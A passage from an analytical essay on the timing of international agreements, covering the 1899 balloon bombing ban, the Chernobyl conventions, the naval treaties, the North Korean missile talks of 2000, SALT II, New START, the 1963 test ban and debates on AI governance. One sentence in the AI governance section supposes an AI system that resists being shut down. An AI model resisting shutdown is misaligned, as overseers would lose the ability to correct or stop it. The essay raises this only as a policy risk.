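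Compensation could also make the weapons ban workable. Once everyone knows who leads, the laggard could offer the leader something worth between 3 and 5, and both would be better off than without a ban. Military rivals seldom give each other cash, but they can trade limits on one weapon for limits on another, as Smith's plan for MIRVs and missile launchers would have done. But compensation doesn't help if both sides are overconfident. Two states that each expect 0.6 from going ahead want 1.2 between them, and the ban produces no gains to cover that.

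Finus and Pintassilgo also tested a case in which countries know they will all benefit equally from cooperation, but not by how much. In that case more information only helps, so the advantage of an early start comes from not knowing who will win.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the main difficulty with early control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can easily change how it develops but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and organisations depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

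The veil of uncertainty and Collingridge's dilemma both concern a lack of knowledge early on, but they affect agreement differently. Governments consent more readily to a rule when they don't know whom it will favour, but they see no reason to adopt one if they don't know whether the technology is dangerous. An early agreement is most likely when governments are fairly sure of the danger and unsure who would benefit from the agreement.

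States do sometimes reach agreement before a technology is in use. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had stationed them there, and in 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them in war. Such treaties are counterexamples to the strict form of Zartman's theory. But they are also the cases in which states had least to lose by giving up the weapon, so they are weak evidence of what states would do about a technology that their armed forces badly want.

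Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct later, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. In a treaty, that could mean a fixed term or a scheduled review. The governments that met at The Hague in 1899 chose a fixed term for their ban on a weapon that hardly existed.

### The balloon declaration of 1899

Russia had called the Hague conference partly because it worried about the cost of rearmament. One proposal was to ban dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. Austrian forces had tried this against Venice in 1849, using unmanned balloons, with little effect. Delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but Captain William Crozier of the American delegation then had the question reopened.

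Crozier argued that delegates were right to forbid bombing from balloons for the moment, because nobody could steer a balloon and its bombs would fall on soldiers and civilians alike. But he thought a craft that could be steered might strike at the decisive point of a battle, shorten the fighting and save lives. He proposed a five-year ban, after which governments could decide again with better information. The conference agreed, and extended the ban to "other new methods of a similar nature". Britain was the only major power that stayed out.

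In 1899 no state had a useful bomber, so the parties to the Hague declaration against aerial bombing gave up almost nothing. The technology then changed quickly. Count Zeppelin's first airship flew in July 1900, and the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. The declaration had already lapsed when the second Hague conference met in 1907 and considered renewing it. Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan declined to sign. The United States and Britain accepted, although Britain had refused in 1899.

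The weapons example partly explains this. France and Germany had the most advanced airships and expected to gain from them, while Britain relied on its navy and had begun to worry about air attack. These interests do not explain why Russia and Japan stayed out of the ban, since neither led in aviation. They may have wanted to keep a cheap option open, or seen little point in a ban without the leading air powers.

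The renewed declaration was to last until the end of a third conference, which the First World War prevented. It bound its parties only in wars in which every belligerent had accepted it, so it had almost no practical force. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya. The delegates in 1907 also strengthened a more general rule by extending the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns to bombardment "by whatever means", which covered aircraft. Powers that wanted to keep the weapon still accepted this limit on its use.

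Crozier's compromise made the ban easy to accept, as Fearon's argument about short agreements would predict. It also put off the decision on a permanent ban until some governments could see what they would lose. Brennan and Buchanan's point about lasting rules suggests that a permanent ban would have benefited more from states' uncertainty about how it would affect them. But fewer states might have signed it, and any that later wanted bombers could have withdrawn.

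### When harm supplies the will

Harm also makes agreement easier, by reducing what a state expects to gain without a ban. In the weapons example, suppose an accident or ruinous expense turns the leader's gain of 3 into a loss of 1. A state then expects 4p − 5 without a ban, which is negative even if it is certain to lead, so it no longer matters whether anyone knows who is ahead. On this reasoning, agreement is hardest when one side knows that it leads but has not yet suffered for it. The United States was in that position with MIRVs in 1969 and 1970.

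The fastest well-known case followed the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and no general treaty required it to. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a state to give prompt warning of a nuclear accident that may send radiation across its borders. The other sets out how states ask for and provide help. The warning convention entered into force a month later.

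Negotiators could move this fast because much of the material was ready. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the IAEA brought experts together to write two sets of guidelines, one on mutual assistance (published in 1984) and one on reporting accidents and exchanging information (published in 1985). Governments had left both sets non-binding. In the summer of 1986, government experts in Vienna turned the guidelines into two draft treaties in about four weeks. *The politics of international regime formation* (Young, 1989) points to the legal groundwork behind the conventions and gives some of the credit to Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, who promoted them.

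The conventions were also modest. Neither sets safety standards for reactors, and the duty to warn does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may choose to report. Chernobyl created enough political will to turn existing guidelines into law, but governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

The severity of an accident is a poor guide to whether a treaty will follow. Three Mile Island, which released little radiation and harmed no neighbouring country, led to American reforms and better international guidelines but no treaty. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale, yet governments responded with only a non-binding action plan. They already had treaties on warning and assistance by then, so Fukushima did not expose as obvious a gap as Chernobyl had.

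The cost of an arms race can open a window for agreement, as an accident can. After the First World War ended in 1918, the United States, Britain and Japan kept planning and building ever larger battleships. Leicht writes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that for years neither good arguments nor the burden on their economies stopped the race, and that a policy window opened when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more naval power.

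The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 took less than three months to negotiate. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers in a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan and 1.75 each for France and Italy. The parties scrapped ships, stopped building most new ships of these types for ten years and capped any later battleship at 35,000 tons.

When governments negotiated the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, each knew roughly how strong the others were, which helped them because they could take existing fleets as their starting point. It also helped that battleships are hard to hide. The treaty worked less well for cruisers. It limited their size but not their number, and the navies began to compete in large cruisers instead. A committee at the conference also considered aircraft and concluded that governments had no practicable way to limit them.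 The powers that had given up the balloon ban in 1907 were now able to restrain battleships, the established weapon of their day, but not the aircraft that would soon threaten them. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which ended two years later.

### Crises that left institutions behind, and crises that did not

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, compares three crises to find out when a shock produces lasting international rules.

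| Crisis | What existed beforehand | What followed internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis of 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III capital rules for banks |
| WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 | A new national cyber centre in Britain, but no international body with jurisdiction | Very little, although Britain reorganised its own crisis response |
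| COVID-19 pandemic | A World Health Organization (WHO) that could not enforce its rules | A Pandemic Agreement that leaves key commitments vague or non-binding |

One account attributes the response to the financial crisis to four conditions. All the major economies suffered at once, so their interests aligned. Experts understood how the panic spread. The institutions needed for a response already existed, and officials had emergency powers that let them act without the usual approvals. The WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but a researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. The COVID-19 pandemic, with more than 7 million officially recorded deaths, was large and urgent enough to force cooperation, but governments disputed its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines.

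Three cases chosen to differ from one another can't show which of these conditions matters most. The institutional explanation is least convincing for the pandemic. The WHO was weak, but the IAEA could not enforce reactor safety in 1986 either, and it still produced two treaties. A better explanation may be that nobody could seriously dispute where the Chernobyl fallout came from, whereas China and the United States argued over the origin of the virus. Wilkinson and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about WannaCry. According to its summary, the attack helped clarify norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, but a footnote dates those norms to 2015, two years before the attack. WannaCry may have given diplomats a vivid example of what the norms already forbade.

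A shock can also damage an existing agreement. Young reports a common view that the United States refused to ratify an extension of the North Pacific fur seal treaty in the 1980s after seal numbers fell sharply. American animal rights advocates thought the arrangement inadequate, and their opposition helped end it.

### Bad terms agreed in haste

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and deny terrorists safe haven. The resolution did not define terrorism, so governments could apply the new obligations to whichever groups they chose. Human rights lawyers have criticised it for helping some governments suppress domestic opponents.

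Haste also affects who takes part. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, wealthy countries wrote most of the new financial rules after 2008, while poorer countries hurt by the same crisis had little say. Leicht cites the 1919 Treaty of Versailles as a warning. Leaders ignored expert advice because the public wanted Germany punished. The negotiations took months, so the treaty is a better example of anger than of haste, and historians disagree about how far it caused what followed. But a crisis caused by another country's AI system could well produce similar anger.

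### Preventive or reactive rules for AI

Leicht thinks comprehensive international rules for AI are very unlikely before a serious shock. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, and neither it nor China wants outsiders inspecting its most valuable models. Smaller powers lack the leverage to push the two to agree. Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. As evidence, he cites an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan left India and several members of the European Union outside the top tier, and he thinks they would have bargained much harder if they had understood what was at stake.

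He thinks even a good compromise would soon be out of date, because each government revises its priorities whenever it realizes AI can do something new. He points to the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation. After AI became a prominent political issue, ministers and heads of government reopened settled questions, and the law almost failed.

This is a serious objection to relying on the veil of uncertainty. The veil helps when governments agree that a technology is important but do not know whom it will favour. Leicht describes governments that disagree about its importance, and they have no common danger to insure against.

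Leicht expects agreements to come after particular events, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a race that has become too expensive. They would be narrow and transactional, and leaders would settle them in late-night crisis meetings. His model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country. The example is awkward because the deal was meant to stop Iran from building a bomb. Leicht concedes that it was preventive, but calls it reactive because the world already knew what nuclear weapons could do. By that standard, a treaty on AI-designed pathogens would be reactive too, even if governments signed it before anyone had built one, since pandemics have already shown the danger.

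Others want limits in place before AI does harm. In September 2025, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for global "red lines" on AI, meaning uses and behaviours that no government should permit. The strongest reason to act early is that some harms may leave no chance to learn from them. A state can survive a reactor accident and then sign a convention, but it may not be able to contain an engineered pathogen or regain control of an AI system that resists being shut down. Collingridge's dilemma also implies that the companies and armed forces using AI will be harder to restrain each year. These arguments concern what governments ought to do, so they could be right even if Leicht is also right in predicting that governments will refuse for now.

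The two positions differ most on the first serious harm. Leicht's strategy works if that harm is large enough to change minds, small enough to survive and clear enough in origin to prevent a quarrel over blame. The origin of an AI failure may not be clear, because investigators may be unable to tell whether the developer, the user or an attacker caused it. Shocks such as the AI incidents of 2026 may also be too small to change minds.

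Both sides can support writing the texts early. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend draft treaties, with red lines already built in, that governments could adopt quickly in a crisis. They cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which had existed as a full draft for years before governments were ready to adopt it. The amendment extended the treaty protecting the ozone layer to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. They would settle the main obligations and the language in advance, make the rest modular so that negotiators could fit it to the crisis, and use existing bodies for enforcement. Leicht also wants modular proposals "in the drawer", written in the language of the ministries that would have to use them.

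A draft on AI will age faster than one on refrigerants. The gases in the Kigali draft stayed the same while governments decided, but a text that defines dangerous AI by the computing power used in training could be obsolete within a few years, so someone has to keep revising it even when no crisis is in sight. Leicht's point about stale compromises also applies to drafts, but less strongly, because no government has yet given anything up to obtain them and officials can revise them easily.

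## How do elections and changes of government close a window?

A draft treaty kept ready for a crisis still needs a government willing to sign it, and governments change on dates unrelated to the negotiation. A government near the end of its term has little time left for technical work. Its promises are also less reliable, because its successor would have to deliver most of what a state offers in an arms agreement, such as aid, trade or continued restraint. The other side may decide to wait for the next government, which might offer better terms and will be in office to carry them out.

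Suppose a state would have to give up a weapons programme, at a cost of 3, in return for benefits worth 10. The outgoing government can deliver 2 of the 10 before it leaves, and its successor would owe the other 8. If the successor keeps the deal with probability q, signing now is worth

2 + 8q − 3 = 8q − 1

If the state waits, the successor offers the same deal with probability s and then delivers all of it, so waiting is worth 7s. If the successor is as likely to keep an inherited deal as to make its own (q = s), waiting is better at any probability below 1. Signing now is better only if a signature makes the successor more likely to keep the deal than it would have been to offer one. If s is 0.2, for example, q must be above 0.3. A state in this position has good reason to ask for benefits in advance, and for public gestures that the next leader would find it awkward to disown.

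An outgoing leader may also concede more than he would have a year earlier, because he wants to finish an agreement before he leaves office. The other side may accept quickly if it expects a harsher successor, but it risks the successor abandoning the agreement, as happened in 2018 when a new US president withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal.

### The North Korean missile talks of 2000

In August 1998 North Korea tested a type of three-stage missile that, with further work, might have been able to reach American territory. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, travelled to Pyongyang in May 1999 to offer better relations in return for limits on nuclear and missile programmes. North Korea responded four months later by agreeing to stop testing long-range missiles while talks continued. The talks stalled in July 2000 when, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-N. Korea Talks End in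 Stalemate*, the United States refused to pay $1 billion a year for an end to missile exports.

North Korea did not send a senior envoy to Washington until October 2000, seventeen months after Perry's trip and a month before the US presidential election. Vice Marshal Jo Myong Rok, the second-ranking man in the military, gave President Clinton a letter from Kim Jong Il, the North Korean leader, indicating that Kim was ready to stop making, selling and using long-range missiles. Jo also invited Clinton to Pyongyang and, according to Chinoy's *No Hostile Intent* (2010), almost pleaded for a positive answer. The Americans would not commit a president to a summit before officials had prepared its results. After hours of haggling, the two delegations announced that the Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, would go first to prepare for "a possible visit" by Clinton. They also declared that neither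 government would have hostile intent toward the other.

Albright met Kim on 23 and 24 October. In her memoir, excerpted as *At the Door to the Hermit Kingdom* (2003), she describes handing him a list of technical questions meant for his experts. He answered them without consulting the expert beside him. American and North Korean officials then met in Kuala Lumpur from 1 to 3 November, where the Americans presented a draft framework agreement and a confidential letter setting out each side's obligations. The fullest account of the terms is a New York Times article by Michael Gordon, which Sigal (2024) quotes at length in *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2001*.

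| Issue | Kim's position in Pyongyang | US position in Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|
| New missiles | None with a range above 300 miles, if other countries launched North Korea's satellites | None able to carry 1,000 pounds further than 180 miles |
| Exports | An end to all sales, including existing contracts, in return for $1 billion worth of goods such as food and coal | An end to all sales, with the amount of aid left open |
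| Missiles already deployed | No inspections and no promise to remove them | A commitment to destroy them, though some officials would have settled for later talks |
| Verification | Satellites were enough | A declaration of the number and types of missiles, and agreed principles for checking it |

The North Korean experts had no authority to bargain over these differences, because only Kim could decide. Robert Einhorn, the chief American negotiator, said "significant issues remain to be explored and resolved", the Arms Control Association reported at the time.

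The White House therefore planned to send Wendy Sherman, its North Korea coordinator, back to Pyongyang. She would have brought a date for a Clinton visit and offered it only if Kim conceded enough. Clinton would then have signed a broadly worded accord and left verification and other technical questions for later.

Americans voted on 7 November, and the dispute over Florida's count left the winner unknown until mid-December. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, held back Sherman's trip and later explained that the president should not go abroad during a possible constitutional crisis. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Clinton's visits to Brunei and Vietnam during the recount. A trip to Pyongyang would have been more controversial, but Sherman could have gone without Clinton.

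After George W. Bush won, Sherman and her colleagues briefed Colin Powell and Condoleezza Rice, who were about to become Secretary of State and national security adviser. Powell was interested but told them that any deal would be Clinton's alone. Clinton also asked Bush directly whether he would object to a summit. Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 1967–2000* reproduces two versions of Bush's reply. In one, Bush was noncommittal and said the country had only one president at a time. In the other, which Clinton gave an interviewer three weeks later, Bush encouraged him to go.

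In a last attempt to avoid the trip, the Americans invited Kim to Washington, but he declined. On 28 December, Clinton (2000) announced in *Statement on Efforts To Improve Relations With North Korea* that he did not have enough time left to prepare an agreement, but that the talks were promising enough to continue. In March 2001 Powell told reporters that the new administration would pick up where Clinton had left off. Bush contradicted him the next day and put the talks on hold.

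### Was a deal within reach?

Sherman said in March 2001 that an agreement had appeared to be "within reach", although critical details remained. Clinton thought he was leaving Bush a nearly complete deal. But a government specialist told Gordon that nobody would know whether there was "something substantial" until negotiators had worked out more of the details. Officials in the new administration suspected that Clinton had been too eager for a foreign policy success and would have accepted a flawed deal.

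The participants also disagree about why Clinton did not go. Albright says that he had to choose between the trip and a final attempt at peace between Israel and the Palestinians. She does not blame the transition or the differences with North Korea. A former senior official told Gordon that Clinton's team had also feared that Bush would not support or complete the deal. Sigal, who had written a book on diplomacy with North Korea, told Gordon that the administration "did not run out of time; they ran out of courage". In his chronology, he calls the Middle East an excuse. Nearly everyone quoted on the American side had a policy to defend, and the sources include no North Korean account of Kim's final position to compare with theirs.

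One way to judge whether an agreement failed because time ran out is to ask what the same two governments would have done with another six months. If only drafting remained, they would probably have signed. If each had refused something the other insisted on, more time would have helped only if one of them changed its mind.

The two sides were converging on exports and future long-range missiles. Since July, Kim had dropped his demand for cash. Morton Halperin, who had run the State Department's policy planning staff, argued at a press conference that a ban on long-range tests in return for satellite launches was worth having by itself (transcribed in the Arms Control Association's *Bush's Deferral of Missile Negotiations With North Korea*, 2001). The United States could have verified such a ban from outside North Korea. North Korea had plainly accepted the main point, and it kept its test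 moratorium until 2006.

But the Clinton administration wanted more than that narrow deal. It wanted to include the missiles already deployed, which threatened Japan and American troops in South Korea, and it wanted more verification than satellites could provide. Albright writes that no agreement was possible without the means to check compliance, and she expected Kim to fight on-site inspection. He had told her that his military was evenly split over whether to improve relations with the United States, which would have made it hard for him to accept inspections at missile bases. Kim might have given way on these substantive disagreements in return for a presidential visit, as he had on cash, but the Americans never tested this.

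The election ended their chance to find out. It also made the broad accord riskier for both sides, because Clinton meant to leave the disputed parts for later, and Bush's officials would have had to negotiate them. Sceptics can add that in 2002 American officials found signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme in North Korea, which would have broken an earlier nuclear agreement, and that North Korea might have broken a missile deal too.

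### SALT II and the wait for ratification

In Vienna on 18 June 1979, President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the successor to the first strategic arms agreements of 1972. The treaty capped each side at 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by 1981, and kept the limit of 1,320 MIRVed systems agreed at Vladivostok. Carter sent it to the Senate four days later, with nineteen months of his term left.

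Three Senate committees held hearings. The Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty in November by only 9 votes to 6, and in December the Armed Services Committee adopted a report against it. Soviet forces then invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate leadership to delay the debate. The White House (1980) said he still thought ratification was in the national interest, but that the invasion made it inappropriate to consider the treaty for the moment.

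People in Washington disagreed at once about what had stopped the SALT II treaty. According to a press report from that week in CIA files, some thought the treaty was already failing before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, while White House officials hoped to revive it within the year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Delay on SALT* judged that a two-thirds vote had become unrealistic, and that the delay would push the treaty so far into an election year that the Republicans it needed would not support it. Withdrawing the treaty would have meant admitting a major defeat, so Carter postponed it. He lost the election in November, and the Senate never took the treaty up again.

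Unlike in the North Korean talks, the two governments had finished negotiating SALT II. The treaty may never have had the 67 Senate votes it needed, in which case the diplomatic window was never fully open. Because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the 1980 election, the Senate never voted on it.

SALT II's limits outlasted the ratification campaign by several years. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, yet as president he promised in 1982 not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The United States did not deliberately exceed any of its ceilings until late 1986, almost a year after the treaty would have expired. Observing the limits required little of Washington. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* notes that American forces were below the limits and could have grown, while the Soviet Union would have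 had to remove about 270 launchers and bombers. Informal observance preserved the limits that suited existing forces, but Moscow never made the cut that ratification would have required.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspected, but could not show, that domestic politics causes such gaps between signature and ratification. More direct evidence comes from bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies from one country that invest in the other. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2013) tested whether the wait depends on domestic limits on the executive, how well governments can foresee obstacles to ratification, and relations between the two partners. It generally found support for all three explanations, with some surprising results.

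A government that expects trouble at home can change the terms before it signs, or not sign at all, so long delays should be most common where leaders misjudge their legislature or where something unexpected happens after the signature. Carter faced both problems. The research covers investment treaties, however, which rarely decide elections, so it is a better guide to which pressures matter than to how long an arms treaty will take to ratify. In the United States, midterm elections such as those of November 2026 can also replace some of the senators who must consent to a treaty, even though the president stays in office.

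### New START: extended in two weeks, then allowed to expire

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but it allowed the two governments to extend it once, for up to five years. During 2020 the Trump administration held out for a wider agreement, at first one that included China and later one that froze all American and Russian warheads. In October Russia offered to combine a one-year extension with such a freeze, but the two sides could not agree on how to verify the freeze. Russia then had little reason to offer more, because Joe Biden had promised to extend the treaty if he won.

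In 2021, a change of government opened a window that had been closing under the previous president. Biden took office on 20 January, and the two governments completed a five-year extension on 3 February. This took two weeks, compared with the roughly fourteen weeks Clinton had between Jo's visit and the end of his term. Both governments already wanted the extension in 2021, they had no new terms to write, and the clause meant Biden did not need another Senate vote.

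The clause could be used only once. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. It stopped cooperating on inspections and data but promised to respect the numerical limits. On 22 September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to those limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump, by then back in office, told reporters in October that this sounded like a good idea, but his government did not formally accept. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, he called for a new, modernised treaty instead.

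Putin's last offer resembled the informal observance of SALT II. It would have limited the number of weapons for only a year, without restoring inspections. The two sides were much further from agreeing on a full successor treaty, because Washington wanted China to take part and Moscow wanted to count British and French weapons. The electoral calendar did not cause this failure, since Trump had almost three years left in office and could have accepted the one-year offer without Senate approval.

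Limits on AI could also have fixed terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement that expires on a set date unless its members vote to extend it. Such a rule is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it gives opponents of the limits a date to organize their lobbying around. The date can also fall too close to a change of government. New START, a ten-year treaty that began in February 2011, came up for renewal sixteen days after a US inauguration, and a slower transition or a less willing new president would have let it lapse. Drafters could avoid this by setting the date in the middle of a presidential term, although New START's second expiry date fell mid-term and the treaty still ended.

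## What makes a negotiation short?

An expiry date may also shorten the talks that produce an agreement, as Fearon's argument implies. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) tested this on a random sample of agreements from several issue areas. Governments took twice as long to negotiate agreements without an end date as those that had one or were otherwise short-term.

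The yearly bargaining game that illustrates Fearon's argument can show where the effect comes from. With a 6-to-4 split and next year's payoffs worth 95% of this year's, the two sides took 4.8 years on average to reach a permanent deal. Suppose instead that the deal lasts N years and that they then bargain again from scratch. The better share now brings an extra 2 a year for N years, not for ever. If A is the present value of 1 a year for N years, the chance p that each side yields in a given year is

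p = 4 / (4 + 2A)

| Length of the deal | A | Chance that each side yields in a given year | Expected delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 67% | 0.1 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 31% | 0.9 |
| 10 years | 8.0 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Permanent | 20 | 9% | 4.8 |

A five-year term cuts the first delay to under a year, but the parties face the same delay at every renewal. Over fifty years they would spend almost eight years without an agreement, compared with about five if they had held out once for a permanent one. They could avoid most of these gaps by keeping the old deal in force while they renegotiate, although this reduces the pressure to settle.

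The real effect of end dates is harder to measure because governments don't add them at random. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) found that states use them more when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out. If that uncertainty makes bargaining harder, end dates save more time than the factor of two suggests. But some of the apparent saving comes from the uncertainty instead if it makes bargaining easier, as the veil of uncertainty would. Negotiators in a hurry may also add an end date because they have no time to settle the terms properly.

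### More parties, longer talks

The best numbers on other causes of delay come from trade. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, timed 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, from the announcement that talks would begin to the announcement of a deal. The average was 28 months. They used a Cox model, which estimates how different factors change the rate at which talks still under way reach a conclusion:

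h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is that rate after t days of talks, h₀(t) is the baseline rate, each x is a feature such as the number of parties, and each β is its estimated effect. A negative β means slower talks. The coefficients are easier to read as percentages:

| Difference between two sets of talks | β | Rate of concluding |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many parties | −0.642 | 36% lower |
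| Parties from more than one region | −0.687 | 50% lower |
| Twice as much trade relative to GDP | 0.585 | 50% higher |
| Twice the average income per person | 0.245 | 19% higher |

(All the coefficients except the regional one apply to logarithms, so the percentages for doubling come from 2 raised to the power β.) The size of the members' populations made no measurable difference and, more surprisingly, neither did the amount they already traded with one another.

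Moser and Rose also list the worldwide trade rounds. The 1947 round had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994 had 123 and took 91 months. More participants slow talks down, but so does a larger agenda, and the agenda grew along with the membership. One round with 38 participants took seven months, while two later rounds with 26 took 16 and 22 months.

Lechner and Wüthrich's *Seal the Deal?* (2016) compared the terms of 198 trade agreements with what each country had accepted in earlier ones, to measure how much more each country was being asked to accept. Democracies generally concluded faster than autocracies, but that advantage disappeared when a deal required new commitments on about 19% or more of the terms examined. The distance between opening positions affected whether talks began, but not how long they lasted. Lechner and Wüthrich's later work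 on the same talks reversed this finding about distance, so it is weak evidence. Häge's *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* used a computer simulation of coalition-building. Talks in the simulation lasted longer when there were more negotiators or when the negotiators were less impatient, and differences in their preferences added very little.

There is less research on weapons. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, complained that nobody had collected data on how states negotiate across a range of subjects, and assembled a database of 170 agreements. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, then studied 168 agreements to see whether it matters who makes the first proposal. When an intergovernmental organisation did so, security talks took longer and talks on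 other subjects were shorter. The Chernobyl conventions, which grew out of guidelines from the International Atomic Energy Agency, fit the finding for non-security subjects. Security talks may take longer because governments resent outside drafts. It could equally be that governments leave the first draft to an organisation when they are already stuck, in which case writing it themselves would not speed up the talks.

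### The talks that never finished

Most of these studies are flawed because they measure only agreements that governments eventually reached, leaving out talks that went on for years and produced nothing.

*Choosing not to conclude* (Konken, 2021) traces 68 attempts by the United States and Canada to negotiate trade agreements between 1980 and 2020, using press releases, leaked cables and archived government websites. It found that 46% had failed. It counted talks as failed if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no stated plan to meet within the next 12.

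| | Average length | Average number of parties |
|---|---|---|
| Successful or ongoing talks | 21.8 months | 3.4 |
| Failed talks | 36.6 months | 9.7 |

Canada spent 113 months negotiating with four Central American countries before it gave up and pursued a deal with Honduras alone. A study that covers only signed agreements leaves out those failed talks. Because the failed talks in Konken's data had more parties and ran longer, Moser and Rose probably underestimate how much additional parties lengthen a negotiation. Konken's cut-off for counting talks as failed is also imperfect, since Canada's talks with a group of European states paused for six years over access to its shipbuilding market and still ended in an agreement.

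Researchers can avoid much of the problem if they know when every proposal began. Schulz and König (2000) followed 5,183 proposals for European Union laws made between 1984 and 1994. About 28% were still undecided at the end of 1995, and they included these as cases that had lasted at least until then. Proposals that needed unanimity took 4.8 times as long as those that a majority could pass, after allowing for subject, type of law and year. Golub (2007) argued that faulty methods had made four studies of EU decision speed unreliable, but he also found that majority voting was faster for the most important kinds of law. The difference seems to have disappeared for directives adopted since 2004, perhaps because ministers often look for consensus even where they could vote. EU members also have permanent institutions and many other dealings with each other, so the 4.8 figure can't be used to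 predict how long a disarmament conference will take.

### The test ban of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a ban on all nuclear tests in Geneva on 31 October 1958. Within days all three had stopped testing, though no treaty obliged them to. In 1959 President Eisenhower proposed starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, but the Soviet Union refused. The moratorium held until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing with a series that included the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in January 1962, after 353 meetings according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The United States resumed atmospheric tests that April.

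The main dispute was over underground tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions in the air or the sea, but seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In 1960 it proposed 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three but withdrew the offer in late 1961. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Khrushchev renewed the offer of two or three. The Americans came down to ten and then to seven, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* recounted in March 1963, but neither side moved further.

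Khrushchev believed that the Kennedy administration would accept two to four inspections, and he had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to agree to two or three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*. He thought he had already met the American terms, so he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. He had a reason for his belief, since a Soviet contact named Zhukov claimed that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him two or three would be enough, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. American officials denied making this offer.

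Khrushchev and Kennedy could not easily compromise on five inspections, midway between Khrushchev's three and Kennedy's seven. Khrushchev had staked his standing with his colleagues on three, and Kennedy needed the votes of 67 senators, when many senators thought seven was too few. This resembles the situation Fearon describes, in which leaders who had trouble getting one offer approved at home keep repeating it. The governments also had not settled how an inspection would work, such as how large an area the inspectors could search.

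The editor in the memorandum's title was Norman Cousins, who ran the *Saturday Review* and campaigned against nuclear testing. He had met Khrushchev in December 1962 and carried messages between him and Kennedy. In the spring of 1963, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and other officials turned to him again. Cousins saw Khrushchev in April and told him that Kennedy regarded the quarrel over the number of inspections as an honest misunderstanding. Khrushchev complained that the Americans had made him look foolish, and he would not accept more than three. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a public gesture. On 10 June, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. The two governments also agreed that month to set up a hotline.

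Cousins had helped to repair trust but had not narrowed the gap on inspections. Khrushchev removed that obstacle on 2 July by saying he would accept a ban that covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. A colleague later told WGBH that Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, told reporters on landing in Moscow that he would have a treaty in two weeks. The talks opened on 15 July and the negotiators initialled a text on the 25th.

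Leaving out underground tests explains why the last round took ten days, but not why it took place in 1963. The Western governments had already offered a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Moscow refused each time. By July 1963 the Soviet Union had finished its big test series, the Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, whose delegates were in Moscow that month. The episode fits Zartman's view that parties who are ready to settle often pick up a proposal that has been around for years.

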